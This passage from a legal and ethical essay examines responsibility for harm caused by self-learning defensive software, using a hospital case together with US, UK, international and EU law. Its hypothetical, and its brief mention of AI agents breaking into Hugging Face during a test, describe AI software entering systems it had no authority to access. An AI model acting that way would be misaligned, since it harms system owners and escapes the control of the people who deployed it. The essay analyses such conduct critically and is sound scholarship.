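2. *Foreseeability*: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew at the time.
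3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one party's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

They then measure the software's autonomy. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and *epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both range from 0 to 1, and their product is the compound autonomy.

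The theorem concerns loops in which people and software influence one another. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any software in a loop with *n* members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint result with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, the shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). The fourth axiom needs them to reach 1, which is possible only if

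Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

They call this limit the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Suppose an analyst and a defender keep reacting to each other, and the defender has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8. Its compound autonomy is 0.72, so each of them can bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, and 0.44 belongs to nobody. Showing the analyst more of the defender's beliefs beforehand can reduce that unassigned share, because it lowers the defender's epistemic autonomy. An audit afterwards doesn't change what either could foresee, so it leaves the share at 0.44.

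Given the bound on foresight, the rest of the proof is simple and correct, but the second axiom is hard to accept. If someone plants a bomb with a 30% chance of going off and it explodes, then under the axiom the bomber bears at most 30% of the responsibility. If nobody else was involved, no one bears the other 70%. Most people would blame the bomber entirely. The example involves no software or loop, so foreseeability and completeness can conflict whenever someone takes a risk that will probably not lead to harm. The example also casts doubt on the other half of the result, that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon, which assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1. For a rare accident, they may not.

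The theorem also allows software to hold a share of responsibility. In a loop of one analyst and one software defender with a compound autonomy of 0.3, the analyst could hold 0.7 and the defender 0.3. But the defender can't answer to anyone, so in practice that 0.3 is missing too. If only people could hold shares, a loop with one person would leave some responsibility unassigned whenever autonomy was above zero.

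A defender run by a single operator probably doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies only when a loop includes a person, and in the original hospital case the defender isolates the gateway without involving anyone. Software that acts without human feedback therefore does not cross the horizon, however autonomous it is. Oddly, giving an analyst the chance to object could create the loop that makes the theorem apply.

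The hospital does have a slower loop, in which staff mark incidents as confirmed, the marks change the policy, and the policy affects which incidents staff see next. But Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that feedback dies down until the loop settles into a single equilibrium, and a defender that jumps from waiting to isolating when one number overtakes another does not fit that assumption well. The impossibility also applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. The intruders and the developer who set the penalty both affected the June harm from outside, so they could bear some of the responsibility that the loop's members cannot.

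Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and it held in every one. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether real systems fit it. In their worked example of clinical software, the compound autonomy is 0.175, below the horizon of about 0.67, so there is no problem under the theorem.

### The nearest human

Outside formal models, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

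One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, which turned a minor accident into a major one. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Press reports focused on human error. A presidential commission recognised the systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

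In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped its stall warning, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under that rule the pilot was the only part of the system that could have failed.

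Elish does not deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She objects that "human error" generally refers to the person at the controls and leaves out the people who designed those controls. A few famous accidents, seen largely through American press coverage, can show that this happens but not how often. She offers the Therac-25 as an exception. The harm came to light slowly, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

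In the hospital case, suppose the analyst's screen shows a warning in June that the defender will isolate the gateway in ten seconds unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She could have stopped the isolation, but to decide well she needed to know that the alerts came from a routine scan and that blood results pass through the gateway. Ten seconds is too short to ring the laboratory. If the defender has been right the last hundred times, she also has little practice at overruling it, and Elish cites research showing that skills fade when automation takes over. An inquiry that put most of the blame on the analyst would make her a moral crumple zone. The developer could say that the product gave her the specified time to object.

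Whatever its effect on safety, staff approval moves responsibility fairly only if the person approving has enough time, information and authority to refuse. If a staff member had ten minutes to decide, a message saying that blood results would stop, and clear instructions to protect them, it would be fair to blame her for approving the action anyway.

### Whom people blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies that asked a total of 1,153 participants how much they blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Perceived unfairness mostly affected how much they blamed developers, while perceived harm had more influence on how much they blamed users. Neither had much effect on how much they blamed the software, which depended on whether they thought machines could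 deserve blame at all. Those who thought so blamed the software as much as the people.

A simple explanation of the software's decision did not change how much participants blamed the software, its developers or its users. This is some evidence against the worry that explanations will draw blame away from developers. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance because it cited race or gender, blame rose for the developers and users but not for the software.

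These results fit the problem of many hands better than a moral crumple zone, since participants did not single out one person to blame. But participants judged descriptions of decisions, whereas Elish expects crumple zones to form around publicised accidents with a named employee at the controls. The researchers also tried and failed to vary how autonomous the software seemed, so the studies don't show whether people would blame a hospital's staff less if the software acted alone.

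### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Somebody could still take responsibility even if nobody is at fault. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for it without having done anything wrong. This is *vicarious responsibility*, responsibility for what someone or something else has done. Goetze's "moral entanglement", which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention, applies the idea to autonomous systems. The main difficulty in the hospital case is that two parties are in roughly the parent's position. The developer built the defender, but the defender acquired the June response on the hospital's network, so each party can say the other is more closely entangled with what the defender did.

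Taddeo and Blanchard, who write about autonomous weapons, propose a "moral gambit" in which people who deploy such a system hope it will work as intended, know that it may not, and accept moral responsibility either way. This is more honest than claiming to have predicted everything. But a hospital that takes this gamble by letting its defensive software keep learning after deployment also risks its patients' health. Its willingness to accept responsibility doesn't show that the patients agreed to the risk, or that it was reasonable to impose it on them.

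Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion, that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, would at least settle whom the family should ask. The danger is that this person becomes a moral crumple zone. If a hospital director accepts responsibility for the defender but cannot restrict what it does, the arrangement mainly protects the people who can. Before accepting, the director should therefore find out who decides which machines the defender may disconnect, and insist on having a say.

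## Where a defender's authority to act ends

*Authority* is permission to do a particular thing on a particular system, from someone entitled to give it. A hospital director, for example, can let the defender disconnect only machines that the hospital controls. Similarly, under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an act on a computer is unauthorised unless the person who does it is responsible for that computer and entitled to decide whether the act may happen, or has consent from someone who is.

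Being able to get into a system doesn't give a defender authority to act there. A cleaner with a master key can open every office, but the key doesn't entitle her to read the files. A defender who enters someone else's system without permission is still intruding, even if the purpose is to repair it.

A working password may not give software the authority to use an account, even if the account holder supplied it. Amazon sued Perplexity in an American court over Comet, an AI browser that logged into customers' Amazon accounts with passwords they had supplied and shopped for them. According to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, the court thought Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, because the access could be unauthorised despite the customers' consent once Amazon had expressly revoked permission. The court's order against Perplexity was on hold during an appeal when the advisory appeared.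 Comet is not defensive software, but a defender that uses somebody else's password could face the same dispute.

### From the hospital's gateway to the laboratory's machine

In the hospital case so far, the defender has stayed within the hospital's authority. The gateway belongs to the hospital, which may disconnect it even without a good reason. A contract with the laboratory might oblige the hospital to keep the link open, but cutting the link would then be a breach of contract rather than hacking.

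Suppose the defender can respond to three alerts in a third way, by logging into the machine that seems to be causing them and stopping the program responsible. The developer meant this for the hospital's own servers. But the laboratory once gave the hospital a support account on one of its machines, so that staff could restart failed transfers, and the password is in a store that the defender can use.

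Logging in has a value of −4.2, slightly better than the −4.5 for isolating the gateway, because logging in keeps the link up. As before, the defender waits until the second spring intrusion lowers the value of waiting to −5.6. In June the routine scan sets off the alerts, and the defender logs into the laboratory's machine and stops the scan.

In this version, the blood results arrive on time and the patient is fine, but a crime is much more likely to be involved than in the original, where the patient was harmed. The defender's reward depends on interruptions and intrusions but not on who owns the machine, so the defender could not learn where the hospital's authority ended.

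The developer could add a penalty for acting on other people's machines, but with a penalty of 10, the defender would still log in to them whenever its estimates for the alternatives were bad enough. Removing the action for any machine outside an approved list would be safer. That list would have to be based on ownership and consent rather than the network's boundary, because a hospital may have leased scanners or other equipment inside its building that it has no right to alter.

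In a third version, the laboratory's machine is in another country. The defender does the same thing and may not be able to detect that the machine is abroad, since a network address does not reliably show where a machine is. But the hospital may now have to deal with two countries' criminal laws and, if a state is involved, international law.

### What the American and British offences require

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It applies to "protected" computers, which in practice include almost any machine connected to the internet. The table gives simplified descriptions of the offences most relevant to a defender under the two countries' laws.

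| Offence | What the person does | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond authorised access, and obtains information | Intends the access |
| CFAA, intentional damage | Sends a program or command that damages a computer without authorisation | Knowingly sends it and intends the damage |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Accesses a computer without authorisation and damages it | Intends the access and is reckless about damage |
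| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Makes a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access to programs or data | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about impairing a computer or hindering access to data |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Does an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage, for example to human life or health services | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about the damage |

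Under US law, "damage" includes making a program unavailable, so stopping the laboratory's scan could count as damage even though nothing broke. None of these offences requires a wish to do harm, so a defensive motive does not by itself prevent a conviction.

The support account is a harder case, because the laboratory did give the hospital some access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence plate database for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. If the laboratory's account allowed its users to stop any program, the hospital could similarly argue that the defender did not exceed its authorised access. But the Court did not decide whether access is limited only by technical barriers or also by contracts and policies. The British test looks less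 favourable to the hospital, because it depends on consent to the act itself, and the laboratory consented only to restarting transfers.

Putting the laboratory abroad would not remove the problem. The CFAA can cover foreign computers that affect American commerce, and the main British offences can apply if either the person or the target computer was in the UK at the time. The host country probably has a hacking law too.

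The laboratory could give wider permission in advance, for instance by agreeing in writing that the hospital's software may stop malicious programs on the laboratory's machine. If the software keeps learning after deployment, however, the laboratory would be agreeing to behavior that neither side had yet seen. The laboratory would be wise to limit its consent to named actions, so that a change in the software's policy could not extend that consent.

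### The worm that tried to help

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw to get into computers, where it deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted them. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia repaired some machines, but it sent out so much traffic searching for new ones that it clogged networks. In September it got into the US State Department's network, and the department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours.

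Welchia had technical access to every machine it entered, and its author apparently meant to help, but none of the owners had given permission. Acting without permission is also a practical problem, because an owner can test a repair first and choose when to restart a machine, while an outsider doesn't know what else depends on that machine. The hospital's defender had just as little information about why the laboratory was running a scan.

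Welchia followed fixed instructions and learned nothing from the machines it entered. Anyone who read its code could have seen that it would break into them, so its author would have struggled to claim that the break-ins were unintended.

### The American provision on defensive measures

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) authorises a company to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another party's with that party's written consent. A defensive measure is anything that, when applied to an information system, detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.

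The authorisation applies "notwithstanding" other laws. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, calls this wording critical to reassuring companies about litigation risk. However, the Act's specific immunity from lawsuits covers monitoring and information sharing, not operating defensive measures.

The definition also excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system belonging to someone else who hasn't consented. That rules out most hacking back. The hospital can isolate its own gateway under this provision, even though the threat was imaginary, because a suspected threat is enough. The laboratory could argue that losing a day's work amounts to substantial harm, but the hospital cut a link on its own side and did nothing to the laboratory's machine. Logging into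 that machine and stopping a program falls much more clearly within the exclusion.

The Act has no separate test for software that learns. It is unclear whose suspicion counts when a defender acts on three alerts that no person has seen. A court would probably accept that the hospital suspected a threat because it set up software to look for one, but that is harder to accept if the software has learned to treat every scan as an attack.

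The provision is in force until 11 December 2026 and continues after that only if Congress acts again. The original law expired on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). In February, Congress renewed it retroactively until 30 September 2026, and a further stopgap extended it to the current December date.

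In early November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries wanted the protections extended through 2035. The House had passed a defence bill that would do this. Section 1706 of the bill would also define artificial intelligence and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the debate had still not started.

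The hospital could still legally isolate its gateway after a lapse, because a company can normally disconnect its own equipment without a special law. An extension would not make it legal to log into the laboratory's machine. The dates matter more for borderline measures whose lawfulness a company would rather not have to prove in court. The Act would still protect anything done before a lapse. But a company could lose its authorisation while its software carried on exactly as before, so checking whether the software has changed is not enough to establish that it still has authority.

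### An act that nobody intended

Suppose British prosecutors consider charging the hospital's security manager, who switched the defender on in January, over the June login. Under section 1 they would have to prove that she intended to get access and knew that the access was unauthorised. They would not have to prove that she had a particular computer in mind. A manager who installed the software to break into whatever machine seemed to be attacking the hospital could be guilty even if she had never heard of the laboratory. This manager, however, expected the defender to log into the hospital's own servers.

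A person could be reckless about whether the defender would go where it had no permission to go and still not fit any of the offences in the table. In English criminal law, people are generally reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. Perhaps the manager switched the defender on despite realising that it might one day get into a supplier's machine. But under sections 3 and 3ZA, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutors would still need to prove that someone knew the act was unauthorised. The American offence of reckless damage similarly requires intentional access.

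American prosecutors might try to prove knowledge through *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who turned off the record of outgoing logins because she suspected what it would show could meet that test. Carelessness is not enough, so a manager who never thought to look at the record would not meet it.

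Live learning makes these elements harder to prove. When the manager made her decision in January, the defender would only wait. It developed the response at issue in spring. It may be that nobody at the hospital or the developer had the necessary knowledge at either time.

If the laboratory telephones in June to complain, the manager will know about the login and that the laboratory objects to it. If she reads the defender's table, she can also see that three more alerts will lead to another login. In *R v Woollin* (1998), Britain's highest court held that a jury may find intention when a result was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. A court would still have to decide whether leaving the software running counts as an act. But it would be much harder to argue that nobody intended the second login than the first.

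The same reasoning could apply to the intruders, if they staged the spring break-ins to make the defender attack the laboratory. They would have the intention and knowledge that everyone at the hospital lacked. Under section 3 of the British Act, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so acting through the hospital's software might not protect them.

These are predictions about how courts might apply old offences to a new situation. The advisory on Mondaq, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, reports no known criminal case under the CFAA about autonomous hacking by AI agents. It suggests that civil courts, at least, could look at the state of mind of the organisations that develop, deploy and supervise an agent. The Amazon case fits this because much of the argument was about access that continued after Amazon had objected,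 not about whether a person had directed each visit.

A legislature could create an offence of recklessly letting software enter other people's systems. This would cover a manager who foresaw the risk and ignored it. It might also deter hospitals from using useful defences, unless the law made clear which precautions were enough.

### Whether international law needs human intent

Suppose the laboratory is abroad, and the hospital either belongs to the government or has a national agency running the defender for it. The laboratory's country might then complain to the hospital's government, not just to the hospital.

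In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that existing rules work badly in this situation. They write that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence "depend on identifiable human intent", which is missing when software chooses a response in milliseconds. If they are right, a state might avoid responsibility by letting its software learn. The only source they cite for the claim is an article on Japan's science diplomacy, so each of the three rules is worth checking.

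*Attribution* is the legal question of whether conduct counts as a state's own. The UN's International Law Commission (2001) set out the standard rules in its articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations under international law. The conduct of a state organ, such as an army or a security agency, is attributable to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Private conduct is attributable if, for example, the state instructed, directed or controlled it.

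This login can be attributed to the state even if nobody intended it, though someone must run the agency or give the instructions. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of a military unit that uses an autonomous capability. The operation is attributable to the unit's state whether or not the unit anticipated the consequences, or could have. He accepts that autonomy can make it harder to find out who was behind an operation, but it doesn't change the legal test.

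If a private company owns the hospital, attribution is much harder. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the conduct. CCDCOE's *State investigates and responds to cyber operations against private actors*, a legal scenario from a NATO-accredited research centre, explains this as control over how an operation begins, proceeds and ends. A government that only recommended the defender would not have that control. A scheme like Cyber Shield might come closer if officials could set the agents' parameters and start and stop them, though the plans are not yet detailed enough to tell.

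*Sovereignty* protects a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about what this means for cyber operations. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that there was any specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France has claimed that any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach of sovereignty. The German government thinks that substantially impairing software may be a breach, depending on the circumstances. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) concluded that it was unclear whether every unauthorised intrusion is a breach or only those above some threshold.

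The June login interrupts one scan and breaks nothing. It is probably a violation on the French view if a state agency ran the defender, but not on the British view. Schmitt says that physical damage clearly counts as a violation and that the prevailing view also includes a permanent loss of function. The login does neither, so it would fall below that threshold.

The disagreement, though, is about effects rather than intent. Schmitt imagines a state that unintentionally causes damage while using autonomous software to map a foreign system. Because intent is not an element of a sovereignty violation, the state is still responsible if the damage is serious enough. He also thinks an honest mistake should not excuse the state, since the victim would then bear the consequences of someone else's error. In his view, the less control a state has over an operation, the stronger the reason it should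 bear the risk. This is nearly the opposite of the worry in the Balsillie paper, and live learning would make the state's position worse.

A state might instead plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the plea fails if the state's own conduct produced the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that chose to let its defender keep learning on live networks would struggle to show that neither condition applied.

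*Due diligence* is a state's duty not to let others use its territory to harm other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice described it as a duty not to "knowingly" allow this. Governments dispute how far the duty binds them in cyberspace. Where it applies, a state can breach it by failing to take reasonable steps against harm it knew about, or perhaps should have known about. If a private hospital's defender kept breaking into foreign machines, and the government knew and did nothing, the government could be in breach even if no one intended the break-ins.

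The claim is wrong about sovereignty and attribution, and for due diligence it confuses intent with knowledge. It would be right about the ban on intervention, which a state breaks when it coerces another state over matters that state is free to decide for itself, such as how to run its elections. Schmitt treats intent as an implied requirement, because a state that coerces another must be trying to take away its choice. A defender that accidentally disrupted an election office would not meet this requirement, though it might still violate sovereignty.

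Yazdinejad and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that private companies will operate most of these systems. A foreign laboratory may find no state responsible for what a hospital's defender did. But that gap in responsibility comes from private ownership, and it would exist even if a human employee had deliberately logged into the laboratory's machine.

They are probably also right that a government whose grid or hospital goes down will not assume that a foreign machine made an error. As a safeguard, they suggest that software should involve a person whenever its action affects systems that another organisation runs. The hospital's defender would then involve a person at roughly the point where the hospital's authority ends.

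### Striking back

Some people think private defenders should have more freedom to act outside their own networks, because police forces are slow and many attackers live in countries that won't arrest them. Members of the US Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but it did not become law either time. It would have given some companies a defence to prosecution if they entered an attacker's machine to identify the attacker or stop the attack.

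One objection is that attackers often work through machines they have already broken into, so a company that strikes back may hit another victim. The hospital's defender made a worse mistake, since there was no attacker at all. The objection is stronger for software that keeps learning after deployment, because a learned habit of entering other people's machines could spread the harm from one false alarm to strangers, whereas a habit of isolating the gateway inconveniences people who deal with the hospital.

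States have a limited right to strike back through *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be unlawful but that aim to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct or repair the damage. Schmitt sees no reason in principle why autonomous software couldn't carry them out. There are several conditions:

- The original attack must be an unlawful act attributable to a state, so the software would need a high degree of certainty about who was behind it.
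- The response must be proportionate to the injury. Harm that nobody foresaw can still make it disproportionate.
- The injured state is supposed to give notice first. Several governments deny that this applies when a warning would spoil the response, but fully automatic retaliation is harder to fit within the rule.

The International Law Commission and Schmitt both hold that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk and becomes the wrongdoer if it has misjudged the situation. A minority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Even under that rule, a state would struggle to justify countermeasures based on three alerts at a gateway.

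*Necessity* is another possible justification. It doesn't require the state to know who attacked, and it can excuse effects on a state that did nothing wrong. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm the other state's essential interests. In the June case, logging into the laboratory's machine was not the only way, because the hospital could have isolated its own gateway, although that would have been bad for the patient.

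### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 that Schmitt quotes defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read loosely, that definition could cover a defender that picks a foreign machine and shuts down a program on it.

However, the original 2012 version of the directive excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace systems, and the January 2023 revision kept the exclusion. The directive's requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and its reviews of new weapons, therefore do not cover military software that defends a network. The exclusion does not permit such software to enter anyone's computer, and the international rules on sovereignty and countermeasures still apply to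 the state that runs it. The directive would not have helped the laboratory either, because it is an internal policy of the American military and does not bind a civilian hospital.

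## When changed conduct counts as a defect or a new product

Product liability law can make even a careful producer pay, but courts usually judge a product by its condition when the producer sold it. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at that time. This rule is sensible for a ladder, since a rung that breaks ten years later may have rotted in somebody's garden. It works poorly for the hospital's defender, because the developer could say that it supplied software that only monitored the gateway, and that whatever was wrong in June arose on the hospital's network.

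Three newer EU laws bear on that argument. The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person, while the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act set conditions for putting a product on the market. Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and installs the defender in January 2027.

### Whether the defender was defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Article 4 lists software as a product, which the old directive left in doubt. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity.

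Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including any ability of the product to keep learning or acquire new features after release, the effects that connected products can be expected to have on it, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any safety-related cybersecurity rules. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it, so defensive software that let an intruder through could be defective.

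Courts must weigh defensive software's ability to learn when deciding whether it is defective, but that ability alone does not make it defective. A recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation of an EU law but is not binding) goes further, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

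The patient has a good argument that people are entitled to expect software sold to hospitals not to learn from two incidents to cut off blood results, and that the developer could have found this problem before release. The developer would reply that such products are meant to cut connections, and that intruders had used the gateway. Much would depend on the instructions. If the manual told the hospital to list the machines that carry clinical data, so that the defender would never isolate them, and the hospital ignored this, the claim that the product was defective looks much weaker.

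### The defence that it was fine in January

The directive keeps the old defence that the defect appeared only after release, but Article 11 withdraws it when the defect is due to software, a lack of safety updates or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4's broad definition, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification of the product.

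Nearly every commercial security product receives updates, so the hospital's developer would probably still have been in control in June and could not rely on what the defender did in January. If the hospital instead ran the defender on a sealed network that the developer couldn't reach, the developer might have lost control on delivery. But a learning product's condition in January includes how it was built to change, so the patient can say that the defect was there from the start, in an update rule that needed only two bad outcomes to reverse the defender's response.

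The developer has another defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would fail for the table of two numbers, because the switch was easy to find. It would be more plausible for a large neural network, but still weak if running copies through a simulated spring would have shown the problem.

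This defence covers roughly the unforeseeable kinds of harm for which Matthias's argument still holds. Under Article 18, a country can still make producers pay for such harm, either by keeping an existing rule or by introducing one for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Whether the producer must compensate the patient could therefore vary by country.

### What the patient has to prove

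The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That would be difficult for someone who knows only that her blood results were late, so the directive provides some help:

- Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
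- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever she cannot prove.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for "obvious malfunction" probably doesn't help the patient, because the defender followed its policy, and isolating machines was one of its ordinary actions. The presumption for complex cases is more promising if the policy is a neural network. If the policy is a table, disclosure alone might settle the matter, since anyone could compare the two values.

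The defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. In a claim against the developer, the record of what happened in spring may exist only at the hospital, which is not the defendant. The patient would then depend on national rules about getting evidence from third parties. A developer that collects no information from its customers' networks might even be better placed in court than one that does. That would be an unfortunate incentive, because the product changes on those networks.

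Under Article 13 of the directive, an act by a third party does not reduce a producer's liability when the product was also defective. If attackers staged intrusions to train a defective defender to cut off the laboratory, the developer still owes the patient the full amount. It also owes the full amount if the hospital was careless, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The developer can't avoid this liability through its contract with the hospital, because Article 15 makes such terms ineffective against the injured person.

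### The hospital and the laboratory

Only a natural person can claim under the directive, so the hospital cannot. If the hospital or its insurer compensates the patient, it may be able to take over her claim against the developer. The hospital needs another legal basis to recover its own losses, such as the cost of investigating the June incident.

The laboratory would get nothing under the directive even if a single self-employed scientist ran it. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover a lost day's work that didn't result from such damage. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so even if the defender had logged into the laboratory's machine and corrupted its files, the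 laboratory would still have to rely on contract or prove fault.

The hospital is not normally a defendant under the directive, because it only uses the product. It could become one if it built its own defender, since Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. It could also become one if it modified a defender it had bought, but only if the change was substantial.

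### Three tests for a new product

EU law treats a product that has changed enough as a new one. It calls such a change a *substantial modification*, and each of the three laws has its own test for it. In the table, a *conformity assessment* is a check by the developer or an outside body that a product meets the legal requirements.

| Law | When a change is substantial | What follows |
|---|---|---|
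| Product Liability Directive | Product safety rules treat it as substantial. Where they set no threshold, it must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter the hazard, add a new one or raise the risk | The ten-year limit on claims restarts. Anyone who made the change outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied the product counts as its manufacturer |
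| AI Act | The developer's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose | The system needs a new conformity assessment |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or changes the intended purpose | The changed product has to meet the act's requirements, even if the original was too old to be covered |

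Learning can meet these tests even if no one alters the product. A recital to the directive mentions modifications due to an AI system's continuous learning, and treats the product as new from the moment of the modification. For the hospital's defender, that moment would probably be the second spring intrusion, which changed its response.

The switch to isolation changed the defender's performance and raised the risk to patients. Under the directive's fallback test, that makes it a substantial modification unless the developer had foreseen in its risk assessment that the defender might learn to isolate a gateway. If the developer had foreseen this, the June defender is legally the same product as the January one; otherwise it is a new product.

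The developer gains nothing from failing to foresee the change. It is liable whether or not the change creates a new product, provided the defender was defective and within its control, and a new product gives injured people a fresh ten years in which to sue. The test could matter more for a defender first sold in October 2026, for example, which would ordinarily remain under the 1985 directive. The patient might argue that the spring intrusions produced a new product, which would fall under the new law. No court has ruled on such an argument.

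The hospital is unlikely to become the manufacturer merely because the software learned on its network. The developer designed the learning and consented to it, so the change was within the developer's control. A hospital would have a much weaker argument that it was not the manufacturer if it replaced the reward with its own against the developer's instructions and then passed the modified software on to a clinic.

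### Whether the AI Act's strict rules apply

The AI Act, the EU's first general law on AI, defines an AI system in terms that cover software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*). The word "may" means that a defender with a frozen policy also qualifies if it infers from its inputs how to act. Adaptiveness alone adds no duties. Most of the act's requirements apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*, and a defender can fall outside that class in several ways.

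The act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exempts the NATO group's agents, and perhaps a national scheme if only an intelligence agency ran it. A product sold to hospitals is not exempt just because an army buys it too.

A system can become high-risk under the act by one of two routes. The first is through a list of uses in Annex III. The relevant entry covers *safety components* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (such as data centres and internet exchanges), road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospitals are not in this entry, so defensive software for an ordinary hospital network is probably not high-risk by this route, however much harm it could do there.

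At a water company or a data centre, the question would be whether the defender is a safety component. Recital 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, gives pressure monitors and fire alarm controls as examples. It seems to rule the defender out, because it excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". However, the EU amended the act in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A new paragraph in Article 6 provides that AI systems whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety *shall* qualify as safety components.

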